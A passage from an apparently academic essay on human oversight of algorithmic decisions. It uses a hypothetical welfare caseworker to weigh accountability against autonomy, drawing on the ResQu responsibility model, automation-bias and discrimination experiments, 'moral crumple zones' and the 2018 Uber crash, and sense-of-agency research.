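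But the passenger should answer only for what he chose, which was how to weigh two lives. The independent standard of control that Abbink and colleagues require would rule out blaming him for a camera that detected the pedestrian too late for the car to brake. Contissa and colleagues also hold that the manufacturer would be liable, along with the passenger, if the knob allowed an illegal setting.

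Even with this limit, having the choice takes away an excuse. A passenger who calmly set the knob to 0.95 a month earlier cannot say that he had no time to think, as a driver who swerves badly in a panic can. Some people might therefore prefer not to have the choice, and a legislature could spare them by requiring one setting in every car. Gogoll and Müller, whom Contissa and colleagues cite, argue that a mandatory setting would be in everyone's interest. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, however, most people seemed to disapprove of a rule requiring cars to minimise deaths, even though they liked the idea of other people riding in such cars.

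Whether the knob increases autonomy also depends on whose autonomy matters. The pedestrian does not control the knob, yet his life may depend on a setting he has never seen, chosen by someone with an obvious interest in the result.

### Can there be too much control?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks people can have too much control. He argues that control can shift blame onto patients, and in *Too Much Control* he claims that it can also hinder de-escalation in war. This might happen if a government is known to control its drones completely. It could not plausibly call a stray strike an accident, so the other side would have more reason to treat the strike as deliberate and retaliate.

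Being able to hold someone responsible may have a drawback, because uncertainty about responsibility sometimes gives both sides a way to back down. This is hardly a reason to prefer unreliable weapons, since a government that controls its weapons well can also investigate a strike and admit a mistake, although its enemy may not believe it.

Di Nucci does not conclude that people should simply hand over control. According to the Living Library's summary of his book *The Control Paradox*, people fear losing control to technology even though they often introduce it to gain control. In an interview with DataEthics.eu, he distinguishes evidence-based advice from decision-making. He thinks doctors must involve patients in the decision to respect their autonomy, but he calls involving them in producing the advice an "irresponsible outsourcing of responsibility".

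With this distinction, the car's passenger and the benefit applicant could also have a say without taking the blame for somebody else's technical work. The passenger might reasonably decide how much risk to accept for a stranger's sake, but he shouldn't have to estimate the chance that swerving will kill him. The agency could let the applicant choose between the software and a caseworker, but it shouldn't make him certify that the software weighs payslips correctly.

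### Recording what the overseer did

To hold a caseworker fairly accountable for a refusal, a tribunal needs to know what she saw, how long she spent on the file and whether she changed the result. The agency could log all of this, but her manager could also use the log to rank her against her colleagues. A caseworker who knows this may stop making unusual decisions, even when they are right.

Requiring her to give reasons only when she overrides the software's advice makes this worse. If 10% of the advice is wrong, she should override it six times a day instead of 1.2. If each written explanation takes her five minutes, the extra 4.8 would take 24 minutes, enough time to decide three more files. She could avoid the extra work and the manager's attention by agreeing with the software.

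The agency can correct this imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of the cases in which she agrees, and by reducing her quota to give her time to write them. It can give the tribunal access to detailed logs while showing her manager only what he needs to supervise her. Mitrou and colleagues want hardware, software and procedures that allow oversight of the whole process, so the records should also cover the people who set the thresholds and quotas.

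Good records can also protect an overseer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) uses the official investigation to reconstruct the Uber crash in Arizona. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about a person's reaction time. The operator had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Without these records, it would be easy to blame only the operator for failing to brake or only the software for failing to recognise the pedestrian.

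An overseer therefore has an interest in some of the surveillance that restricts her, but not equally in all of it. To defend herself after a wrongful refusal, she might need proof that the applicant's letter was not on her screen, but she would be unlikely to need a record of every pause in her typing.

### A person who only seems to be in charge

Records also matter because the person whose name is on a letter may have had no influence on the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish whether a person can meaningfully influence a particular case from whether a person appears to be involved. The table illustrates their four categories with examples from a welfare office.

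| | A person can influence the case | No person can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a caseworker reads the letter and decides | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk signs a refusal she cannot change |
| **The process appears automated** | "Faux automation": an online form conceals a contractor who sorts applications | "Full automation": software decides, and the agency makes this clear |

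"Skeuomorphic" comes from design, where it describes a feature, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera, that imitates an older version of a product. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns away a driver for having a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The driver may think a good argument could persuade the clerk, but the clerk has no power to make an exception.

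This is bad for both goals. The driver wastes his effort on someone who cannot help him, and may lose a real chance to contest the decision. The clerk gets complaints about a rule she did not make. The public is also less able to discuss whether it wants full automation, because people don't realise they already have it.

Hidden human involvement causes different problems. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe the Kiwibot, a food delivery robot at Berkeley that workers in Colombia steered by sending instructions every five to ten seconds. Few customers would be harmed by not knowing this. But an applicant who chose an automated decision for privacy would have good reason to object if a contractor was secretly reading his file. If the contractor made a mistake, the applicant also wouldn't know there was a person whose conduct he could question.

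A person with no power over a decision can still be useful. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite the debate over whether doctors should give grave prognoses through a robot. Many people think such news needs a person to soften it. A clerk could explain a refusal kindly and help the applicant appeal, but she would need to tell him plainly that she cannot change the result.

### Does explaining a decision obscure responsibility?

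Chiodo and colleagues claim that arrangements of people and machines involve an unavoidable trade-off between legal responsibility and technical explainability. They model these arrangements as oracle machines, a computer science term for abstract computers that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their model, the outside source is a person.

They classify arrangements by the number of "real queries". Roughly, a query is real if different answers can lead to different possible outputs. The person's power to stop the machine does not count.

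- In **trivial monitoring**, the machine asks no real queries. The person can only let it finish or stop it, so any output it gives is the same whoever is watching. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function independent of her.
- In **endpoint action**, the machine asks one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
- In **involved interaction**, the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

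Their example is a route planner. A driver might accept or reject a single route, pick one from a list, or work with the planner on where to go, when to leave and how often to stop. In the welfare office, a caseworker who can only sign or withhold her signature is a trivial monitor. If she can choose between granting and refusing, she performs an endpoint action. If she tells the software whether the letter is genuine and it uses her answer to choose its next question, she is in an involved interaction.

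Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction because each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But they think a longer chain of questions and answers makes it harder to tell which human or machine decision had the most impact. An endpoint action reveals less about the process but makes the person's contribution easier to identify.

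The formal definitions separate the three classes precisely, but they contain no measure of explainability or responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues argue for the trade-off in prose, and calling it "unavoidable" is too strong. If software applies a published income limit and a caseworker approves the result, the decision is easy to explain and her part in it is clear. The Uber operator was a trivial monitor in their terms, yet it was hard to divide responsibility fairly between the operator and the company.

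The trade-off can nevertheless arise. Suppose the software asks three questions and grants the benefit if at least two answers favour the applicant, and all three go against him. An auditor with a complete log can fully explain the refusal, but changing any one answer would not have changed the result. If one caseworker gave all three answers, she is still clearly the person to question about them, but if three officials gave one answer each, each can truthfully say that changing her own answer would have made no difference. Responsibility is harder to assign here because of the number of people more than the number of questions.

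Courts can sometimes assign liability without resolving such uncertainty. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the courts divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. Dividing liability this way could compensate a refused applicant, but it would not show which official had made a mistake.

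Chiodo and colleagues say that the person's agency grows as the machine relies more on her answers. With the route planner, that person is also the traveller. In the welfare office, however, the software could ask the caseworker 20 questions without giving the applicant any say. Putting some of the questions to the applicant would do more for his autonomy. The trade-off therefore affects his autonomy only indirectly, through his interest in understanding how the office reached its decision.

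### Which conflicts remain

Some of these conflicts come from confusing one person's autonomy with another's. If discretion matters because it lets the applicant get a decision that fits his situation, he loses nothing when the caseworker has to justify her decision to a tribunal. He still wants the agency to be flexible about his missing payslip but predictable enough for him to plan next year, but accountability did not create that conflict between his own interests. Similarly, capping the knob's selfish settings restricts the passenger, but can also protect pedestrians and carry out a decision the public made through its legislature.

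A conflict remains when the person whose autonomy is at stake must also answer for the decision. If the passenger has a real choice about whose life to favour, he or she bears some responsibility for making it. The caseworker can answer for her judgement only if someone may examine how she used it. Her claim to be left alone is fairly weak because she exercises power over other people, but it still justifies limiting the records to what bears on her decisions.

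Another conflict remains when one person's choice makes it harder to protect others. An applicant who wants no human to read his file has a stronger claim to be left alone than the caseworker does, because the file is about his own life. But if every applicant wanted this and the agency always complied, nobody would discover that the software was ignoring their letters.

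## Evidence on whether human overseers can answer for decisions

A tribunal can fairly blame a caseworker for a wrongful refusal only if she could have prevented it. Anyone who relies on overseers for accountability therefore assumes that overseers make a real difference to decisions and that people blame them only for what they could change. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in simplified tasks, and found that neither is reliably true.

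### Measuring the overseer's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to quantify an overseer's effect on outcomes. They distinguish her role responsibility, the duties she is accountable for, from her causal responsibility, her actual contribution to the outcome. The ResQu score measures only causal responsibility, as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known.

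"Uncertainty" here means Shannon entropy, written H and measured in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, then H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Where a machine gives yes-or-no advice and a person makes the final choice, the score is:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's advice. H(X|Y) measures how uncertain her decision is to someone who knows the advice. The score is 0 if the advice determines her decisions and 1 if her decisions are independent of it.

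In the welfare office, the software advises refusal in 30% of files and the caseworker overrides 2% of its advice. If she is equally likely to override advice to refuse and advice to grant, she refuses 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 30.8% of applicants, which gives H(X) = 0.89 bits. For someone who knows the advice, the only uncertainty is whether she will override it, and a 2% chance of that has an entropy of 0.14 bits. Her score is 0.14 / 0.89, or about 0.16.

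| Share of advice she overrides | Share of applicants she refuses | H(X) | Uncertainty left once the advice is known | ResQu score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.8% | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 38% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula doesn't account for whether overrides are correct, so the caseworker in the last row could have raised her score by overriding advice at random. Suppose the advice is wrong in 20 of 1,000 files. A caseworker who corrects exactly those 20 makes no mistakes and scores about 0.16. If she instead reverses the advice in 200 files at random, she will on average correct four errors and introduce 196 new ones, which gives her an error rate of 21.2% and a score of 0.75.

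A low score doesn't prove that the caseworker is rubber-stamping, either. If the software were always right, a caseworker who correctly worked out every case for herself would always agree with it and score 0. She could still catch an error if the software made one, which is what a tribunal would want to know. The score is therefore most useful alongside an independent measure of how often the advice is wrong.

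Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to an operator. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has some information of her own. If she and the machine's designers give errors the same weight, her score depends mainly on how her ability to tell targets from other objects (her sensitivity) compares with the machine's. Her score falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers, and is close to 0 when it is more than triple, because she rarely has a good reason to override the machine even though she has full authority to do so.

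The model does not account for time, so it gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only veto it and may react too late. But it does show that a person contributes something when she has independent information or is better at choosing the action. A caseworker has such information if she reads letters that the software cannot process, but not if she sees only the software's score.

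### Responsibility taken and responsibility felt

People are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in the laboratory. (The paper misprints the formula, subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y).) Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played the role of factory quality inspectors. Each saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it was a sound item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two groups overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed the software's classification.

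Half the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one. Everyone worked with two systems, an accurate one that caught 87% of defects and a weaker one that caught 69%. They completed 100 trials with each, gained or lost points on every trial, and then rated their own contribution. In the table, the "ideal" score is what a perfectly rational participant would have had.

| Participant's own ability | System | Ideal score | Measured score | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
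|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students with low ability and an accurate system took on nearly four times the ideal share. They overestimated their own judgement, and although they did affect the outcome, they mostly made it worse. They would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light.

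How responsible participants felt followed the measured scores fairly closely, but it depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed. An agency that tells its staff how accurate its software is may therefore leave them feeling less responsible for the result, whatever they do with the files.

In a second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two equally sensitive systems. One was set to miss almost no defects, so it caught 99.6% of them but also flagged 65% of the sound items. The students' measured score was 85% with this system and 43% with the one set to match their own priorities. People can evidently take back control from software set to priorities they don't share. A caseworker might do the same with software tuned to prevent overpayments. But the students were told after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a caseworker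 may never learn that she wrongly refused someone.

Douer and Meyer stress that all three measures are averages and do not assess responsibility for a single past event. A low score could help an agency see that the caseworker's job has little influence, but a tribunal could not use it to decide whether she should have noticed the letter in one applicant's file.

### Do overseers correct bad advice?

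Psychologists call the tendency to defer to automated systems and check less for oneself "automation bias". It produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker makes an error of commission if she signs a refusal that the system wrongly recommended, even though the employer's letter open on her desk contradicts it.

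*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares what 41 policies require of overseers with research on what people can do. Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so the criticism does not cover officials who set the rules beforehand. Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require that overseers have discretion to override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works.

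Quasi-automation may be enough to avoid the limits on "solely" automated decisions, as Wagner also warned. Discretion gives people a larger role, but they often use it badly. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies that require "meaningful" oversight defines it, and the measures they suggest have a poor record. In several studies, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

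Judges tend to defer too little rather than too much. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override advice to release defendants before trial, and that many treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that in another study a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. The review also covers a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Deference therefore varies with the person, the task and probably the person's standing.

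Overriding badly and failing to override are different faults, and the difference matters for accountability. A judge who ignores sound advice and jails someone has made a real choice, and a higher court can ask her for reasons. She is a fairly good candidate for blame, even though she is a poor safeguard against error. A clerk who never had a chance to disagree can't prevent errors and can't fairly be blamed for them. Green's evidence on judges is therefore stronger evidence against relying on overseers to catch errors than against the idea that they can answer for decisions.

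### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The largest recent test with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They describe the experiment in detail in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

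The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who did timed addition and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Some decided alone. Others had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told professionals with AI advice which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

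The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without any AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the discriminatory AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the overseers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, and find no automation bias. A single overseer who matched this average, with advice that favoured each side equally often, would have a ResQu score of about 0.99. She would be almost entirely "responsible" in the model's sense, even though the bias in the advice would still have shifted her choices.

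The Centre announced the results in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluding that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well for choices of this kind. But it paid participants for picking good performers and not for being fair, and the generic AI was the more accurate predictor. It therefore shows that professionals do not reliably resist discrimination when they have a financial reason to go along with it. It is a weaker test of whether they could find a hidden error if their employer wanted them to. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said that at work they also put the company's interests before their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

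### Newer experiments

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters, is more encouraging. It scored how fairly different ways of finding candidates treated men and women, with higher scores meaning fairer treatment. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed them and chose whom to pursue, the score was 0.791, compared with 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand. Human review removed at least four-fifths of the difference between the AI and the manual search. Recruiters who searched by hand after seeing the recommendations scored higher still. Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the recruiters could look for other candidates, which may partly explain the more encouraging results.

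Explanations may also work better when they address the specific fault. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants judged parole cases unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer. Most earlier work had measured whether people thought an AI was fair, but not what they then decided.

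Accuracy figures can miss an effect on the overseer, though. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received recommendations performed no better or worse than people without them, but became more inclined to give a positive answer on the same evidence. Suppose a caseworker flags suspicious claims. With such recommendations, she might flag more honest people and miss fewer dishonest ones. Her manager would see no change in her accuracy, and she probably wouldn't notice the shift either, which makes it awkward to ask her afterwards why she decided as she did.

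All of this evidence is limited by how oversight has been studied. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. A caseworker has colleagues, a quota, and applicants who telephone. These could make her more or less careful, and studies of artificial tasks can't show which.

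### How oversight can protect a bad system

Overseers have a weak record, and Green argues that a policy creates a false sense of security when it requires oversight that people cannot provide. Overseers then help to legitimise the systems they fail to correct, which lets agencies adopt algorithms that the public would otherwise reject.

Green's example is *Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to use a risk score because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. The court worried that such scores might be inaccurate or biased, or might violate due process, but relied on judges' discretion to prevent these problems. Green points out that a risk score can't improve sentences unless it is allowed to change some of them. If the court thought the tool too unreliable to decide alone, it should have examined it more closely.

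The Austrian employment service used a similar defence for an algorithm that helps determine what support job seekers receive. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the output only a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the software's successes and blame staff for its failures.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to introduce such an error-prone tool.

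These examples show that leaders can use oversight as an excuse. They can't show how often this happens, or whether an agency would have abandoned its software if the law had not let it point to a human. Answering that would require comparing agencies with and without such rules, and Green's argument does not rest on such a comparison. Still, agencies have a clear incentive to use oversight this way, because naming a reviewer costs much less than replacing a faulty system.

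### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Elish calls a person in the Detroit officers' position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may likewise absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, despite having had limited control over what happened.

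One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they rarely did so. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but a verdict of "pilot error" omits the role of automation, which had greatly reduced their practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when the sensors failed.

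In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility for a crash between the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. Participants mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid it.

This is stronger evidence than a list of scandals because it concerns the step from what people are able to do to how much they are blamed, on which the accountability position depends. But it measures opinions about described crashes, while a court has to apply legal tests. It also contrasts somewhat with Douer and Meyer's factory experiment, where students rated another person's responsibility lower when the system was accurate. The students may have been more lenient because they had just done the job themselves or because nobody had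 been hurt.

### The crash in Tempe

The most discussed real case is the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. Uber settled with the family of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, within two weeks. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. The case never reached a jury because the operator pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

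This case is only partly a moral crumple zone, because the operator could have changed the outcome and deserved some of the blame. The car's warning came far too late to help, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for a warning. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause.

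The board also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators badly, and had no adequate way of dealing with the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation that usually works. The company had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. People with time to think could have made any of these choices differently months beforehand.

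The legal outcome was unfair mainly in how it divided responsibility. A working accountability system would have held both the operator and the company's managers to account. The operator answered in criminal court for a few seconds of inattention. The company paid compensation, but no manager had to defend in court the decision to rely on one person's unbroken attention.

### Are these only failures of design?

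Defenders of human control can accept nearly all of this evidence and say that it describes bad oversight. Uber gave one person a task that people are known to do badly. The welfare agency gives its caseworker 7.5 minutes and hides the letter. Some accounts of meaningful human control require overseers to have ability and authority that match their responsibility. Neither arrangement meets that requirement, so on these accounts their failures are not evidence against arrangements that do.

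Some evidence supports human oversight. The recruiters improved on the AI's recommendations. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. People also use advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. Green considers it an open empirical question how much such measures could help.

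But Green doubts they could go far enough. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Even an overseer who caught every error could not fix a system that is unjust when it works correctly. By making the system more respectable, she might make it harder to hold accountable the leaders who chose it. That last objection supports holding leaders accountable as well, but it doesn't show that the overseer can't answer for her own part.

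The defence would be untestable if every failure counted as proof of bad design, so its supporters need to say in advance what good design is and what results they expect from it. An agency could test those predictions by randomly assigning staff to different working conditions, slipping files with advice known to be wrong into their ordinary caseload, and intercepting the results before they affected any applicant. It would need to count both the errors that caseworkers catch and the correct advice that they reverse.

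Suppose a caseworker with enough time and the full file catches 80% of wrong advice and mistakenly reverses 5% of correct advice. Both rates matter because errors may be rare.

| Per 1,000 files | Advice wrong in 2% | Advice wrong in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software alone | 20 | 100 |
| Errors she misses | 4 | 20 |
| Correct advice she reverses | 49 | 45 |
| Errors after her review | 53 | 65 |

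The reviewer improves the less accurate system and makes the more accurate one worse, with the break-even point at an error rate of about 6%. Below that rate, having her review every file would not improve the agency's accuracy, though she might still help with the doubtful ones. But she catches four out of five wrong recommendations in both offices, so it is fair to hold her accountable in either one and ask why if she misses the applicant's letter.

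Supporters would also need evidence about blame, because better working conditions do not automatically stop people from blaming the wrong person. If the participants in Beckers and colleagues' study are typical, people will keep blaming the person nearest to the harm even when they know she could do little about it. An agency's disciplinary records would show whether it punishes caseworkers less for errors that the software concealed from them, and whether the managers who set the quotas ever appear in those records.

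## Evidence on whether human involvement preserves autonomy

A caseworker who has time, the full case file and the power to change the result can fairly be held accountable for her decision. It is harder to determine whether her involvement gives her, the applicant or the public more autonomy. No questionnaire measures autonomy directly, so researchers have mostly measured whether people feel in control, whether they think a procedure is fair, or what they would give up to make a decision themselves.

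*Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can play a central causal role without feeling in control. For example, if the agency's software recorded the caseworker's overrides and then reversed them overnight, she would feel as much in control as before until she found out.

### Supervising an automatic pilot

Psychologists call the experience of causing something through one's own actions the "sense of agency". They can ask people about it or measure "intentional binding", the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. For example, someone who presses a key and hears a beep 500 milliseconds later might estimate the delay at 450.

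In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues applied both methods to automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight and had to avoid other planes. The computer always detected the conflict, but its share of the remaining work varied.

| Level of automation | Who chooses the new heading | Who enters it | Who presses the button to activate it |
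|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Participants estimated the delay between the activation and a message about whether the manoeuvre had worked. After nine trials at each level of automation, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. Each increase in automation made the delays seem longer and lowered the ratings.

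People pressed the same button at the three lower levels of automation, but felt less responsible for the manoeuvre when the computer had done more of the work beforehand. A caseworker who only signs the software's recommendations is much like someone who only presses the button. If the result also applies to her, signing recommendations would preserve less of her sense of agency than working out the answer herself.

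The participants also reported feeling that they were doing less when they really were doing less, so the experiment can't show how people feel when they only appear to have control.

### Giving a computer instructions

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied people who tell a computer what to do. Their second online experiment included 47 participants in the analysis. Pressing a key made the computer say "left" or "right", and a game character then moved in that direction to win or lose points. In some rounds participants chose the direction, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

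Participants showed intentional binding between their keypress and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement. Choosing the direction themselves did not affect the binding. But when asked directly, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and had not caused it if the computer had chosen. They took little credit for the computer's random choices, even when those choices won points.

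Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility should encourage them to reflect on their instructions, because intuition alone is unreliable. The result also casts doubt on intentional binding as a measure of control, since intentional binding did not distinguish people who had steered the character from people who had started something like a coin toss.

Other work adds to the doubts about intentional binding as a measure of the sense of agency. In four experiments, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025, *Intentional binding decreases during learning*) found that binding could weaken as people learned when to act, though only under certain conditions. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. People's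 explicit judgements are probably better evidence, though people can judge themselves too favourably.

Those judgements usually favour systems that leave the person more to do. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), 18 of 20 participants felt more in control of a spreadsheet with an assistant that guided them than with one that did the whole task, and 16 of 20 felt the same about a design program. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), 27 people responded best to automation they could understand and reverse.

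In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine using household robots. Their sense of agency depended mainly on whether the robot acted by itself and whether a third party programmed or operated it. Participants cared more about keeping control in risky tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

However, taking part in more steps doesn't always help preserve autonomy. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) tested an assistant that helped people reply to emails by asking them questions. Participants felt less agency with it than when they wrote without AI or gave an AI their own instructions. Chiodo and colleagues recommend that machines ask people more questions, but someone who only answers questions doesn't choose what is asked. A caseworker who answers 20 questions about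 a file might likewise feel that she is just filling in a form.

### Why help can feel like control

The master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024) uses research on the sense of agency to defend Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control. Tiebosch cites a 2015 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people could feel more agency when a computer helped them perform well than when they had direct control but performed badly. On this view, which fits the account's tracking condition, people keep their sense of agency when a system does what they intended, even if they give up some operational control.

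The evidence supports the psychological claim that human involvement makes people feel in control better than the philosophical claim that it gives them control. The philosophical claim requires tracking, which means that the system would act differently if the person's reasons were different. Someone who gets the result she wanted may feel in control without knowing whether the system would have responded to different reasons.

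*Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more agency over an automated object when it responded to their action in a way that was irrelevant to the task. A software company could use this effect in a welfare office. A file that flashes when a caseworker clicks on it might make her feel more involved, even if the click doesn't affect the decision.

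### Do professionals keep their own judgement?

A short experiment cannot show how years of working with software affect someone's judgement. In the interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), seven IT workers expected to keep or increase their autonomy. One reasoned that people would remain the decision-makers because "the law cannot get hold of AI, someone has to be accountable". But Wagner's drivers and border officers were also accountable, and they had very little real choice. Half of the participants who cared for patients expected to lose some autonomy as AI made decisions for them, although one thought this would free up time for other things.

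These are people's predictions about their own future, and they don't measure skill or discretion. To measure the caseworker's skill, the agency could test how well she decides a set of files without advice before it introduces the software, then test her again on similar files two years later. To measure her discretion, it could count how often she departs from the usual result and ask independent experts to judge her reasons, which the ResQu score doesn't measure.

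The agency would also need to check whether a caseworker's standards had shifted without affecting her accuracy, as happened in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. If software gradually made her more inclined to suspect fraud, she would be applying a standard she had never chosen. This is closer to a loss of autonomy than a low score for felt control is, because she cannot endorse or reject a change she hasn't noticed.

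Making the final decision does not necessarily protect a caseworker's autonomy. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that people who use AI assistants do not control what an assistant does just because they can decide whether to use its output. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. A caseworker who can grant, refuse, ask for a document or refer a file to a colleague should feel freer than one who can only sign, and she would also be freer.

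### Does the applicant want a person or a hearing?

Most research on affected people asks what they think is fair. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that most earlier studies comparing human decision-makers with fully automated ones found that people considered humans fairer. Suggested reasons include that human decision-makers seem easier to persuade and can consider things that are hard to quantify. Fewer studies compared full automation with a combination of people and software, and their results were inconclusive.

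Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested human oversight and the right to contest separately. They showed 267 people a story about a fictional bank customer whose loan application had failed, then asked them to rate the process. Versions of the story differed in whether a person oversaw the software, whether the bank explained the decision, and whether the customer could contest it.

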